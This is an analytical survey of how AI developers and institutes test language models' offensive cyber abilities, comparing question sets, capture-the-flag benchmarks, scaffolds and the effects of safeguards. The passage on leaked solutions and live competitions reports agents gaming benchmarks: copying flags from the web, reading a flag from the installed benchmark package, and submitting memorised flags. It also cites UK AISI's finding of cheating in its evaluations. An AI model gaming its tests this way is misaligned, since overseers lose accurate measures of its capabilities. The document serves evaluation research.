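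The test format also changed which model looked better. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well above Gemini 1.5 Pro because its answers varied more and so met the condition for half credit more often. In Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved almost everything, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's score stayed at about 0.2.

The gains on the wider memory errors were smaller and had more causes. Some successful attacks had not crashed the program consistently, so Glazunov and Brand added a checker that detects memory errors reliably. That alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. With twenty attempts, the model scored 0.42 with Meta's prompt and 0.76 with Naptime. With one attempt, Naptime scored 0.36 against 0.32 for Meta's prompt, so most of its advantage on these problems appeared only when the model could try repeatedly.

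Some of the programs also had an unintended solution that was much easier than the planned one. Glazunov and Brand removed it and reran the tests, which cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. The table shows these corrected results.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's original one stated that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72.

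It is still unclear how much of Naptime's advantage came from reasoning at length, from the tools or from seeing the results of each step. A run that allowed reasoning but no tools would have helped answer that. Still, few comparisons of test formats are as clean as this one, because the model, the problems and the number of attempts can all be held constant. The gap between a model's scores on WMDP-Cyber and Cybench, however, could come from the subject matter as much as the format.

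Both formats required the model to exploit a program, though, so the experiment is better evidence about how to run a hands-on test than about whether to replace a question set. Meta's restricted format also made models look less capable than they were, whereas the usual complaint about question sets is that they make models look more capable.

#### How far the conclusion changed

The new tests contradicted Meta's finding that models could barely solve these problems. The buffer overflow problems went from nearly impossible to fully solved within two months, and could no longer distinguish GPT-4 Turbo from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Glazunov and Brand called for harder and more realistic benchmarks.

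But Project Zero largely agreed with Meta about the practical significance. It described the models' vulnerability research as "admittedly rather basic" and expected that models would have to improve substantially before they affected the daily work of security researchers. Every program in the benchmark contains a flaw, and the attacker always reaches it in the same way. In a large piece of real software, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control, and a perfect score on 100-line programs is no evidence that a model can do this.

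Naptime later became Big Sleep, which found a vulnerability in a widely used open-source project. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Hasnain quotes the team's warning that the results were "highly experimental". The team thought a fuzzer, a program that bombards software with automatically generated inputs, would probably be at least as effective if tailored to the target. Finding one real flaw showed that the approach could work outside a benchmark, but not how often it would.

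### Version 3: people with a model and a model alone

A month after the Naptime post, Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, alongside *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The paper added a human study, autonomous attacks in a small cyber range and simulated phishing conversations to Meta's cyber tests.

#### The human study

Sixty-two Meta employees completed the study. Half were offensive security experts and half had technical backgrounds but little or no experience attacking systems. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers used a version of the model without moderation and did not tell participants which model it was. They divided the task into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining full control,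 and checked participants' reported progress against their command histories.

The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. On phases they reached in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster on average with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. For the novices, the p-value was 0.34, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if the model had no effect.

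Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". The study rules out a dramatic effect, at least on these tasks. No novice completed all four phases with the model's help, even though Hack The Box users had mostly placed both machines in the three easiest of ten difficulty categories. But the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The novices completed only 32 of a possible 124 phases without the model, and Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only large effects.

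Another problem is that everyone used the model in the second hour, although Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first. Participants may have done better in that hour because they had just practised, or worse because some sessions ran late and they had meetings to attend. At least one person hesitated to interrupt the model's long replies because observers wanted to see the complete output. The study's design gives no way to measure these opposing effects.

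Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model. People's feelings about it barely correlated with how much faster they became, so surveying users would have been a poor substitute for measuring their performance.

Despite its weaknesses, this was a better test of uplift than the 2023 study by UK AISI and Trail of Bits, which had no comparison group. It also addressed how much a model helps a human attacker, a question that Google's researchers later said autonomous challenges leave open.

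#### Autonomous attacks

For the autonomous test, Wan and colleagues gave a model control of a Linux machine and told it to attack a Windows server, with goals based on the behaviour of real ransomware groups. They ran the test 85 times, for 100 steps each, with the runs split roughly equally among Llama 3 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B.

All four models could scan the network and identify what was running on it. Llama 3 405B sometimes recognised a vulnerability but failed every time it tried to exploit one. Every model achieved a medium-risk goal in at least one run, but none achieved a high-risk goal. The models performed this poorly even though the prompt included a list of supposedly leaked passwords, one of which worked on the server.

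Llama 3.1 405B, the public version of the largest model, got the perfect score on the short version of CyberMetric, so a perfect score on general security questions isn't evidence that a model can carry out an attack.

Language models also scored these runs, and Wan and colleagues found that a judge model sometimes gave credit for things that had not happened. Such errors would make the models look stronger than they were, so they don't undermine the finding of weak performance. The simple setup is a bigger concern. The agent could run commands and see the results, as Glazunov and Brand recommended, but Wan and colleagues used no advanced prompting, fine-tuning or specialised agent design, and they acknowledged that a skilled attacker might get better results.

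Wan and colleagues also reran the exploitation problems from version 2 with the old single-answer prompt. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures), which they considered incremental progress. They cited Naptime's improvements and planned to explore such tools in future work. Naptime had changed the models' ranking, so a lead in the single-answer format is weak evidence that Llama was better at exploitation.

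### The decision on Llama 3

Wan and colleagues considered Llama 3's cyber risk acceptable because they thought attackers were unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents built on it, and because they judged its risks comparable to those of other leading models, both open and closed. In simulated phishing conversations, for example, human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. They did not set a score that would have counted against release.

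The comparison with other models is less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because OpenAI can monitor and block people who use GPT-4 Turbo, but Meta cannot do that to someone running Llama on their own computer. Qwen2, another open-weight model, is a fairer comparison, and Meta's judge model rated it as more successful at phishing than Llama.

Meta's main safeguard, a filter called Llama Guard 3, has the same limitation, since someone who downloads Llama 3 405B to attack others can leave the filter out. Llama Guard 3 blocks harmful requests and replies, and Meta recommended that companies hosting the model use it. When it checked both requests and replies, it cut the model's compliance with attack requests by about half, but it also blocked 10% of borderline but harmless requests.

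Once a model is released, anyone can use it with a better agent built later. Meta therefore needed to estimate what Llama 3 could do with much more effort behind it, which testing with a simple agent could not show. OpenAI later made a more serious attempt at such an estimate with gpt-oss, and even that newer model stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold. Meta was therefore probably right about Llama 3, but it had weaker evidence.

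### CyberSecEval 4 and the Muse Spark reports

The fourth version of CyberSecEval, released in 2025, focuses more on defence. Meta describes its new AutoPatchBench as a test of whether an agent can repair security flaws automatically. In its comparison of benchmarks, *SeCodePLT* (2024) lists 136 AutoPatchBench cases, all in C or C++.

Meta also worked with the security company CrowdStrike on *CyberSOCEval* (2025), which tests models on the work of teams that monitor an organisation's security alerts. Models answer questions about records of what a piece of malware did, or about reports on attackers. The malware records can run to 128,000 tokens. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes both tasks as multiple-choice. On the main measure, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one.

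Meta introduced multiple-choice cyber questions two years after it launched the suite. Cyber Security News puts models' accuracy at about 15% to 28% on malware analysis and 43% to 53% on threat intelligence. The Meta and CrowdStrike researchers wrote that current models were "far from saturating" the tests. They also found that models trained to reason at length gained less on these tests than they do in mathematics and coding. Strict marking lowers every model's score, but much of the difficulty comes from interpreting long and messy evidence.

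The hands-on parts were harder to prepare for others to use. UK AISI adapted *CyberSecEval 4* for its own testing software and included the malware and threat-intelligence questions, but left out the prototypes for autonomous attacks and automatic patching until they have "more grounded implementations".

Meta now publishes its risk judgements separately from the benchmark suite. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists cybersecurity as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, along with chemical and biological threats and loss of control. Meta has promised reports on its most capable models, covering test results, the reasons for each release and where its tests fell short.

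In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks of its Muse Spark model acceptable for use within its Meta AI assistant. This claim is narrower than the one about Llama 3, because Meta controls the assistant and can change its protections after release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an updated model that outside developers can also use through Meta's API.

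Muse Spark Contemplating reasons for longer than the ordinary model and coordinates several agents. Changes like these can raise scores on hands-on tests a lot, but Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* places Contemplating at the same risk thresholds as the ordinary model.

Meta also had outside testing. According to Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Muse Spark reliably solved straightforward challenges and solved four of the six hard or expert-level ones at least once. It could scout a target and sometimes break in, but it completed no full scenario in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten. Meta's models had improved greatly since Llama 3 failed at every exploit it tried, but they still struggled to link the steps of an attack.

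## xAI and Amazon, which published knowledge and hands-on scores side by side

xAI and Amazon each tested a model on cyber questions and on capture-the-flag challenges and published both results in the same document. At both companies, scores on the questions rose from one model to the next without a clear rise in the hands-on scores, and neither company rested its verdict on the questions. xAI relied first on outside testing and then on Cybench. Amazon relied on challenges and expert tests that it ran with its content filters switched on.

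### Grok 4 and an outside test

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July. Fourteen months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. The scores appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August.

xAI removed the safeguards before testing what the model could do. Grok 4 answered 79% of the WMDP-Cyber questions correctly and solved 43% of Cybench's challenges without guidance. For Cybench, xAI used Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, and gave the model tools such as code execution. It did not state how many attempts or steps the model had, so it is hard to compare the 43% with the 45% that US AISI measured for o1 in ten attempts.

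The question score alone shows that Grok 4 knew the subject well, but not whether it knew more than a professional. xAI's later cards give human scores on WMDP's biology (61%) and chemistry (43%) questions but none for cyber.

Alone, the Cybench score shows that Grok 4 failed more than half of the tasks, but not how a typical professional would have done on them. Neither score shows whether the model could carry out a whole attack.

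xAI based its conclusion on something else. Outside testers had found that Grok 4's ability to carry out an attack from start to finish was below the level of a human professional. The company gave the same reason for deciding that its ordinary policy of refusing harmful requests was enough protection in cyber. It did not name the testers or publish their scores, so nobody outside can check the finding that mattered most.

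In biology, by contrast, question scores led to extra safeguards. Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of practical virology on which human experts scored 22.1%, and xAI added filters against requests related to biological weapons. xAI also considered biological weapons the greatest danger, so outscoring human experts was probably not the only reason it treated biology differently. It also noted that few topics in cybersecurity are useful only to attackers, which makes a high cyber score harder to interpret as a sign of danger.

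### Five more Grok models

xAI published both scores for its next three models, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). It changed its cyber tests in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and again in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Date | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench, unguided | Other hands-on tests of ability | xAI's conclusion on cyber |
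|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 79% | 43% | outside testing, no score published | below a human professional in complete attacks |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 81.4% | 30% | none | unchanged from Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 84% | 39% | none | similar to other leading models, well below human level |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 53% | none | no substantial increase in risk |
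| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 83.2%, published in August | not reported | CyberGym 80.4% | most useful to defenders |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.1% | not reported | CyberGym 79.7%, CVE-Bench 39.8% | gains mainly in defence |

The two tests rank the first three models differently. Grok 4 scored lowest on WMDP-Cyber and highest on Cybench, while Grok 4.1 scored highest on WMDP-Cyber. xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast, a quicker and cheaper model, had dangerous capabilities close to Grok 4's but below them. That fits the Cybench scores but not the WMDP-Cyber scores. The biology and chemistry scores had also fallen, though, so xAI may not have been weighing the two cyber scores against each other.

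For Grok 4.1, xAI drew its cyber conclusion from Cybench alone, even though the model had gained five points on the 1,987 knowledge questions. That gain is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The falls on Cybench are much less certain, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 11 points. Cybench shows no improvement over Grok 4, but it isn't good evidence that either newer model was worse at hacking.

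The 39% is not a possible share of 40 tasks, since 15 solved tasks would be 37.5% and 16 would be 40%. xAI must have averaged several attempts or left out some tasks. If it used a different procedure for Grok 4, that would explain some of the difference.

Grok 4.20 improved on both tests. xAI still listed its WMDP-Cyber score, but the card's cybersecurity section describes only Cybench. xAI had previously compared its models with human professionals, but it now argued that Grok 4.20's Cybench score did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and that the model therefore did not add much risk.

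The claim about the frontier is easy to accept, since Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench at about the same time. But only vetted partners could use that model, while anyone could use Grok 4.20 in xAI's consumer apps. Grok 4.20 could therefore give the public new capabilities even if it was well behind the best model. Outside testers examined an early version of Grok 4.20, but xAI describes their work as tests of refusals and deception. xAI ran its own cyber tests only on the single-agent version, although it also offers a multi-agent version.

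#### Whether WMDP-Cyber had saturated

A score of 91% leaves much less room for improvement than the 79% of eight months earlier, particularly if some of the answer key is wrong. xAI did not give saturation as its reason for no longer relying on the questions, though it would be a natural one. The timing does not fit that explanation well, because xAI had already left the question score out of its reasoning for Grok 4.1, which scored 84%.

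The WMDP-Cyber questions could also still distinguish between xAI's models in August 2026. Grok 4.6 scored about seven points higher than Grok 4.5, a gap of more than six standard errors. It is unclear whether the questions could distinguish between the best models from different companies, because the other leading developers rarely publish their scores.

### CyberGym and HackerBench

xAI, by then also using the name SpaceXAI, published the Grok 4.5 card in July 2026. The card reports WMDP scores only for biology and chemistry, and its two cyber tests, CyberGym and HackerBench, are hands-on. xAI gave no reason for dropping WMDP-Cyber or Cybench.

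A month later, xAI again reported WMDP-Cyber scores, for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but listed them under biological and chemical capabilities. It did not explain the placement either. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had mentioned WMDP as a benchmark to align with the consensus on biosecurity, so the company may have come to see the whole collection as a biology test.

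The placement makes the role of the cyber score unclear. xAI treats the tests under that heading as checks against the thresholds in its framework, and it reported that Grok 4.6 was below the thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses. The card does not give the thresholds. If one of them applies to WMDP-Cyber, the score on those questions could by itself count against a Grok model. This is less likely because the introduction to the tests mentions only biology and chemistry.

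#### What the two tests measure

In CyberGym, an agent must reproduce crashes caused by known software vulnerabilities and build working exploits for them. xAI turned off its usual safeguards for this test to measure ability. HackerBench, xAI's own suite, has tasks that resemble capture-the-flag challenges and require several skills in sequence. It also includes requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should complete.

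xAI published only the refusal results from HackerBench. Grok 4.5, with its safeguards on, complied with 7.8% of the harmful or doubtful requests, against 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, and it refused none of the harmless ones. These figures measure how well the safeguards work. They give no information about how good the model is at the tasks, so in July CyberGym was the only published score for Grok 4.5's cyber ability.

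Safeguards can also greatly distort a hands-on score, as happened with CyberGym. In the first version of the card, xAI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0%, far below Grok 4.5's 80.4%, and noted that Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any of the vulnerabilities. Six days later xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, the score Anthropic had measured without safeguards. It also added GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which both scored above 83%, so Grok 4.5 went from first place to third.

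The comparisons were still rough after the correction, because xAI took other companies' scores from their own system cards where it could. GPT-5.5's score was 73.7% in July and 81.8% in August. Grok 4.5's score fell from 80.4% to 79.0%, a bigger change than Grok 4.6's 0.7-point lead over it. Differences of a point or two on CyberGym are therefore weak evidence of which model is stronger.

#### Useful to defenders

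xAI described Grok 4.5's cyber ability as most useful for finding and fixing flaws, and less so for carrying out complete attacks. The July card has little to support this. CyberGym measures an offensive skill, and neither test measures repairs or complete attacks.

The August card has better evidence. On SecureCodeReview, an internal test of whether an agent can fix security flaws without adding new ones, the score rose from 49.4% for Grok 4.5 to 58.7% for Grok 4.6. On CVE-Bench, which requires exploiting known flaws in web applications, it rose from 35.2% to 39.8%. The largest hands-on gain was in defence, as xAI claimed, but the company still published no test of a complete attack. It gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and reported that they corroborated its results. As with Grok 4, it did not publish their scores or name those who did the cyber work.

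Grok 4.6 still failed three-fifths of CVE-Bench a month before OpenAI retired the benchmark as saturated, so saturation depends on which company's models are tested. Some of the gap between the companies' results may come from different test setups.

### Amazon's Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, published in July 2025, centres its argument on the gap between knowledge and practice. It compares Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model, with the earlier Nova Pro. The knowledge test pooled public sets of security questions on subjects such as types of vulnerability, secure coding and network traffic analysis. The practical test used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. These were probably the whole of Cybench, which has 40 tasks and is the source of the examples the paper discusses.

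Amazon presents the scores in a chart and reports a clear improvement on the questions but no consistent improvement on the challenges. It infers that greater knowledge "did not translate into a higher capacity to execute real-world attacks".

Judged by the question scores alone, Nova Premier would have seemed more useful to an attacker than Nova Pro, but the challenge scores suggested no change. Amazon's interpretation of the two results together is plausible, but its tests are too weak to establish it.

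One reason is the small number of tasks. If Nova Pro had solved 8 of the 40 challenges, for example, Nova Premier would have had to solve about 16 for the difference to reach the conventional two standard errors. A moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed, while the pool of knowledge questions may have been large enough to reveal a small one.

Amazon also scored each item on a single response, so the model had one attempt at each challenge, while other testers often allowed ten or more. "Single response" probably means one run with tools, because Amazon's descriptions of individual runs include commands and their output. If the scored runs instead allowed only one answer and no tools, the test was closer to the single-answer format that had made models look weak on Meta's exploitation problems.

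#### Filters and willingness

The most serious problem is that Nova Premier's content filters were on. Of the six challenges the researchers describe, Nova Premier solved only the easiest, a simple reverse-engineering task. In a Python challenge, it had the right approach, but the filters blocked it before it could write the exploit. In a challenge about a memory error in a compiled program, it recognised the weakness and then stalled. In three cryptography puzzles, it outlined a correct method but did not finish.

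Amazon's researchers thought the unfinished cryptography attempts probably reflected safety training and not a lack of technical knowledge. If they are right, the model may have been able to do more than it did, and their conclusion about its capacity fails. They had set out to measure the model's "willingness to operationalise that knowledge into real attacks", which is reasonable to test in a finished product, but a test with filters on can't separate willingness from capacity. The zero that xAI first gave to Claude Opus 4.8 is an extreme example of the same mistake.

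The inference may still be correct, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in much the same way on UK AISI's web task. xAI's results are also better evidence than Amazon's, because xAI removed its safeguards and still found that question scores rose from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 while Cybench scores did not.

Amazon's biology and chemistry results don't follow the same pattern. Nova Premier gained only two points over Nova Pro on WMDP's biology questions and three on its chemistry questions. It gained 14 points on multiple-choice questions about errors in laboratory procedures and 13 on a test that required it to find and correct such errors in its own words. All of these are written tests, but scores rose more on the more practical ones, so Amazon's data do not support a general rule that knowledge improves before practical skill.

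#### The expert studies

Amazon's own security teams also tested Nova Premier. They tried over many exchanges to get its help developing malware that modern detection software would miss, and they had it search for serious flaws in older versions of open-source projects, from before the developers had fixed them. The teams reported that the model deflected such requests, or that the filters intervened when the conversation turned to advanced techniques. They concluded that the model met the company's safety requirements for cyber.

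This is evidence about the protections, and Amazon published no score for how far the experts got. The protections also matter less if people can get around them. In Amazon's biology tests, outside experts found that the model directly answered 44 questions they thought it should definitely have refused.

Amazon had outside reviewers for weapons and for automated AI research, but it names none for cyber. METR, which reviewed the AI research tests, noticed that filters had also been running during some of them and recommended repeating part of the work with the safeguards off. Repeating the 40 cyber challenges that way would have shown how much of the result came from the filters.

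## Hands-on tests reach their own ceilings, 2025 and 2026

Hands-on cyber tests saturated too. By December 2024, an agent could solve nearly all of InterCode-CTF, a set of school-level challenges from 2023. Cybench, a professional-level set released in August 2024, saturated after about a year and a half.

### InterCode-CTF and the effect of a better agent

InterCode-CTF has 100 challenges from picoCTF, the practice site for school students that UK AISI also used in 2024. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original study. Google's researchers reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and a specialised agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 in September 2024. Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 81 out of 85, or 95%.

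The team, from Palisade Research, did this with models already on sale, mainly GPT-4o. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks when given one attempt at each and 43 when given ten. The researchers then let the agent see its whole history of commands and results, installed more tools, and had the model write out its reasoning before each action. These changes alone raised its score to 83%. For the final version, they raised the limit to 30 turns and had a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan partway through. The agent had up to five attempts per task.

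They also undid their changes one at a time to see what each was worth:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| none | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| no plan | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| old method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and action | 71 |

GPT-4o working on its own therefore went from solving 43 tasks to solving 79 without new training. The earlier scores had largely reflected the scaffolds, and the set was already close to its ceiling when those scores came out. Glazunov and Brand had found a similar result with Meta's buffer overflow problems.

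The jump from EnIGMA's 72% to 95% is partly due to scoring a smaller set of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources that the agent could not reach, while EnIGMA's score covers all 100. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, which is 85%. The reduced set also had only one binary exploitation task and two web tasks, so a perfect score in those categories is weak evidence of skill.

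Memorisation may also have inflated the score. When stuck, an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. The researchers therefore told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Without those nine tasks, the success rate would still be 95% (72 of 76). But this check would not detect a model that remembered someone else's solution to a challenge, and Turtayev and colleagues thought that GPT models had probably seen part of the set in training.

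"Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents" concluded that language models had surpassed the high-school level in offensive security, declared the InterCode-CTF benchmark saturated and recommended harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 score of 74 out of 76 supports that conclusion.

### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

When Cybench launched, unguided agents solved only its easiest tasks. The table shows later results. Testers counted success in different ways, so only rows with the same method are directly comparable.

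| Model | Released | Tester | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | US AISI | average of single attempts, 40 tasks | 26.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | US AISI | Pass@10, 40 tasks | 45% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI | number of attempts unknown | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic | average of single attempts, 35 tasks | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic | average of single attempts, 35 tasks | 100% |
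| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | xAI | number of attempts unknown | 53% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | average of single attempts, 35 tasks | 100% |

Claude's average single-attempt score rose from 26.5% to 100% in about 16 months. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%.

Some sources give Opus 4.6's Cybench score as 93% and others as 100%. The 100% in the table comes from the comparison Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, which averaged 30 attempts per task. AI World, a news site, also gives about 100% but describes it as Pass@30. The 93% could be a result for the full set, since 37 of 40 tasks is 92.5%, or a single-attempt average from an earlier round of testing. The difference matters little here, because a model at 93% has about three tasks left to solve. According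 to AI World, Anthropic called Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 system card in February, two months before it did so for Mythos Preview.

Cybench does not distinguish Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. On a simulated network attack that UK AISI ran in April 2026, however, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22.

Cybench was still useful for weaker models such as Grok 4.20, which scored 53%. WMDP-Cyber, a question set released five months before Cybench, arguably stayed useful longer. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on it, but this comparison is between different companies' models, and nobody has published Opus 4.6's WMDP-Cyber score.

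### Leaked solutions and live competitions

Old public challenges may also make models look better than they are, because the solutions are online. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tested this by entering agents in five live competitions in 2025, where the challenges were new and no model could have seen the answers. For comparison, they used 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

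Giving each agent its own account in a live competition would fill the scoreboard with extra teams, but sharing one account would let an agent see which challenges the others had already solved. Lee and colleagues therefore put a program between the agents and the competition's server. It keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

Researchers ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agents, with three attempts per challenge and a budget of about $3 per attempt. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and agent did better on the old set, and the three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

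The gap could mean that the models had seen solutions in training, or that the old challenges were easier. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, suggest that the two groups were about equally hard, but these ratings cover whole events and only roughly indicate how hard a single challenge is. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

They tried to separate the two explanations by instructing the models in the prompt to rely on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. Success on the old set fell from 49 to 35 of 360. The drop is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

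Their other experiment is more convincing. When they gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old set rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag itself from an outside source. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag in it. This result applies only to agents with internet access, but UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

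Live competitions solve the problem of leaked answers, but they cannot be repeated. Next year's model cannot take the same test under the same conditions, so a higher score might only mean an easier event. The time limit also kept Lee and colleagues from repeating their runs often enough to calculate reliable error margins. They recommend using live competitions as the main evidence and the old test sets as a supplement.

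### UK AISI's apprentice and expert tasks

Most of the challenges UK AISI used in 2024 were private, which makes its results a better guide to progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together tests of more than 30 models. On apprentice-level tasks, AISI measured success rates below 9% in late 2023, while the best models of 2025 succeeded half the time. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, meaning one that usually requires more than ten years of experience.

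The 50% is not comparable with the apprentice scores in the 2024 joint reports, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 36% in November. The 36% is a Pass@10 score, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, while the 50% is the average success rate over ten attempts. Claude solved five of the 14 tasks in at least one and at most all ten of its attempts, so its average success rate over all 14 was between 3.6% and 36%. Comparing 36% with 50% therefore understates the improvement, possibly by a lot.

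The Trends Report also defines "apprentice" inconsistently, as less than one year of experience in its summary and one to three years in its glossary. The glossary matches the scale UK AISI used elsewhere, so the summary may just be loosely worded. The institute had also roughly doubled its suite to 96 tasks by July 2026. It compares models over time on 70 of them (18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

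The institute also tested how much its own scaffold limited models' scores. After two weeks of work on the agent's prompts, tools and structure, the same model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The published averages are therefore still lower bounds on what the models can do.

No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In that test, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two harder levels and up to 2.5 million on the two easier ones. If the expert level had only about eight tasks, as in the later comparison set, the 73% figure comes from a very small sample of tasks.

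Longer attacks were still hard for models at the end of 2025. In one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, a chain of nine flags led through a simulated network. The institute published results for the first three and tested each one separately, so a model that failed the first could still try the second. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but mostly failed the other two. OpenAI's own ranges had been harder still. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that all current models scored 0% on five range scenarios, and it added results with hints for comparison.

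### The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to study it, then work up to taking control of all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Unlike an all-or-nothing challenge, the range also shows how far a model got when it didn't finish, through the number of completed steps.

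| Model | Tested | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by April 2026 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 steps on average, full attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | full attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | full attack in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | July 2026 | about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
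| DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight | July 2026 | less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. An early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. That difference could easily be chance, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. However, the newer version also completed UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before. The early version had got stuck in its ordinary office IT section.

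The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, published in summer 2026, reports the newest result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The test is therefore already some way towards its ceiling.

Results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. UK AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap. A run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these four models finished the range, but an attacker could afford many attempts at these prices.

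### Why the time-horizon estimates became unreliable

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given probability. METR introduced the method for software tasks, and UK AISI adopted it for cyber. The general idea is to fit a curve to a model's successes and failures, for example

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is then $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

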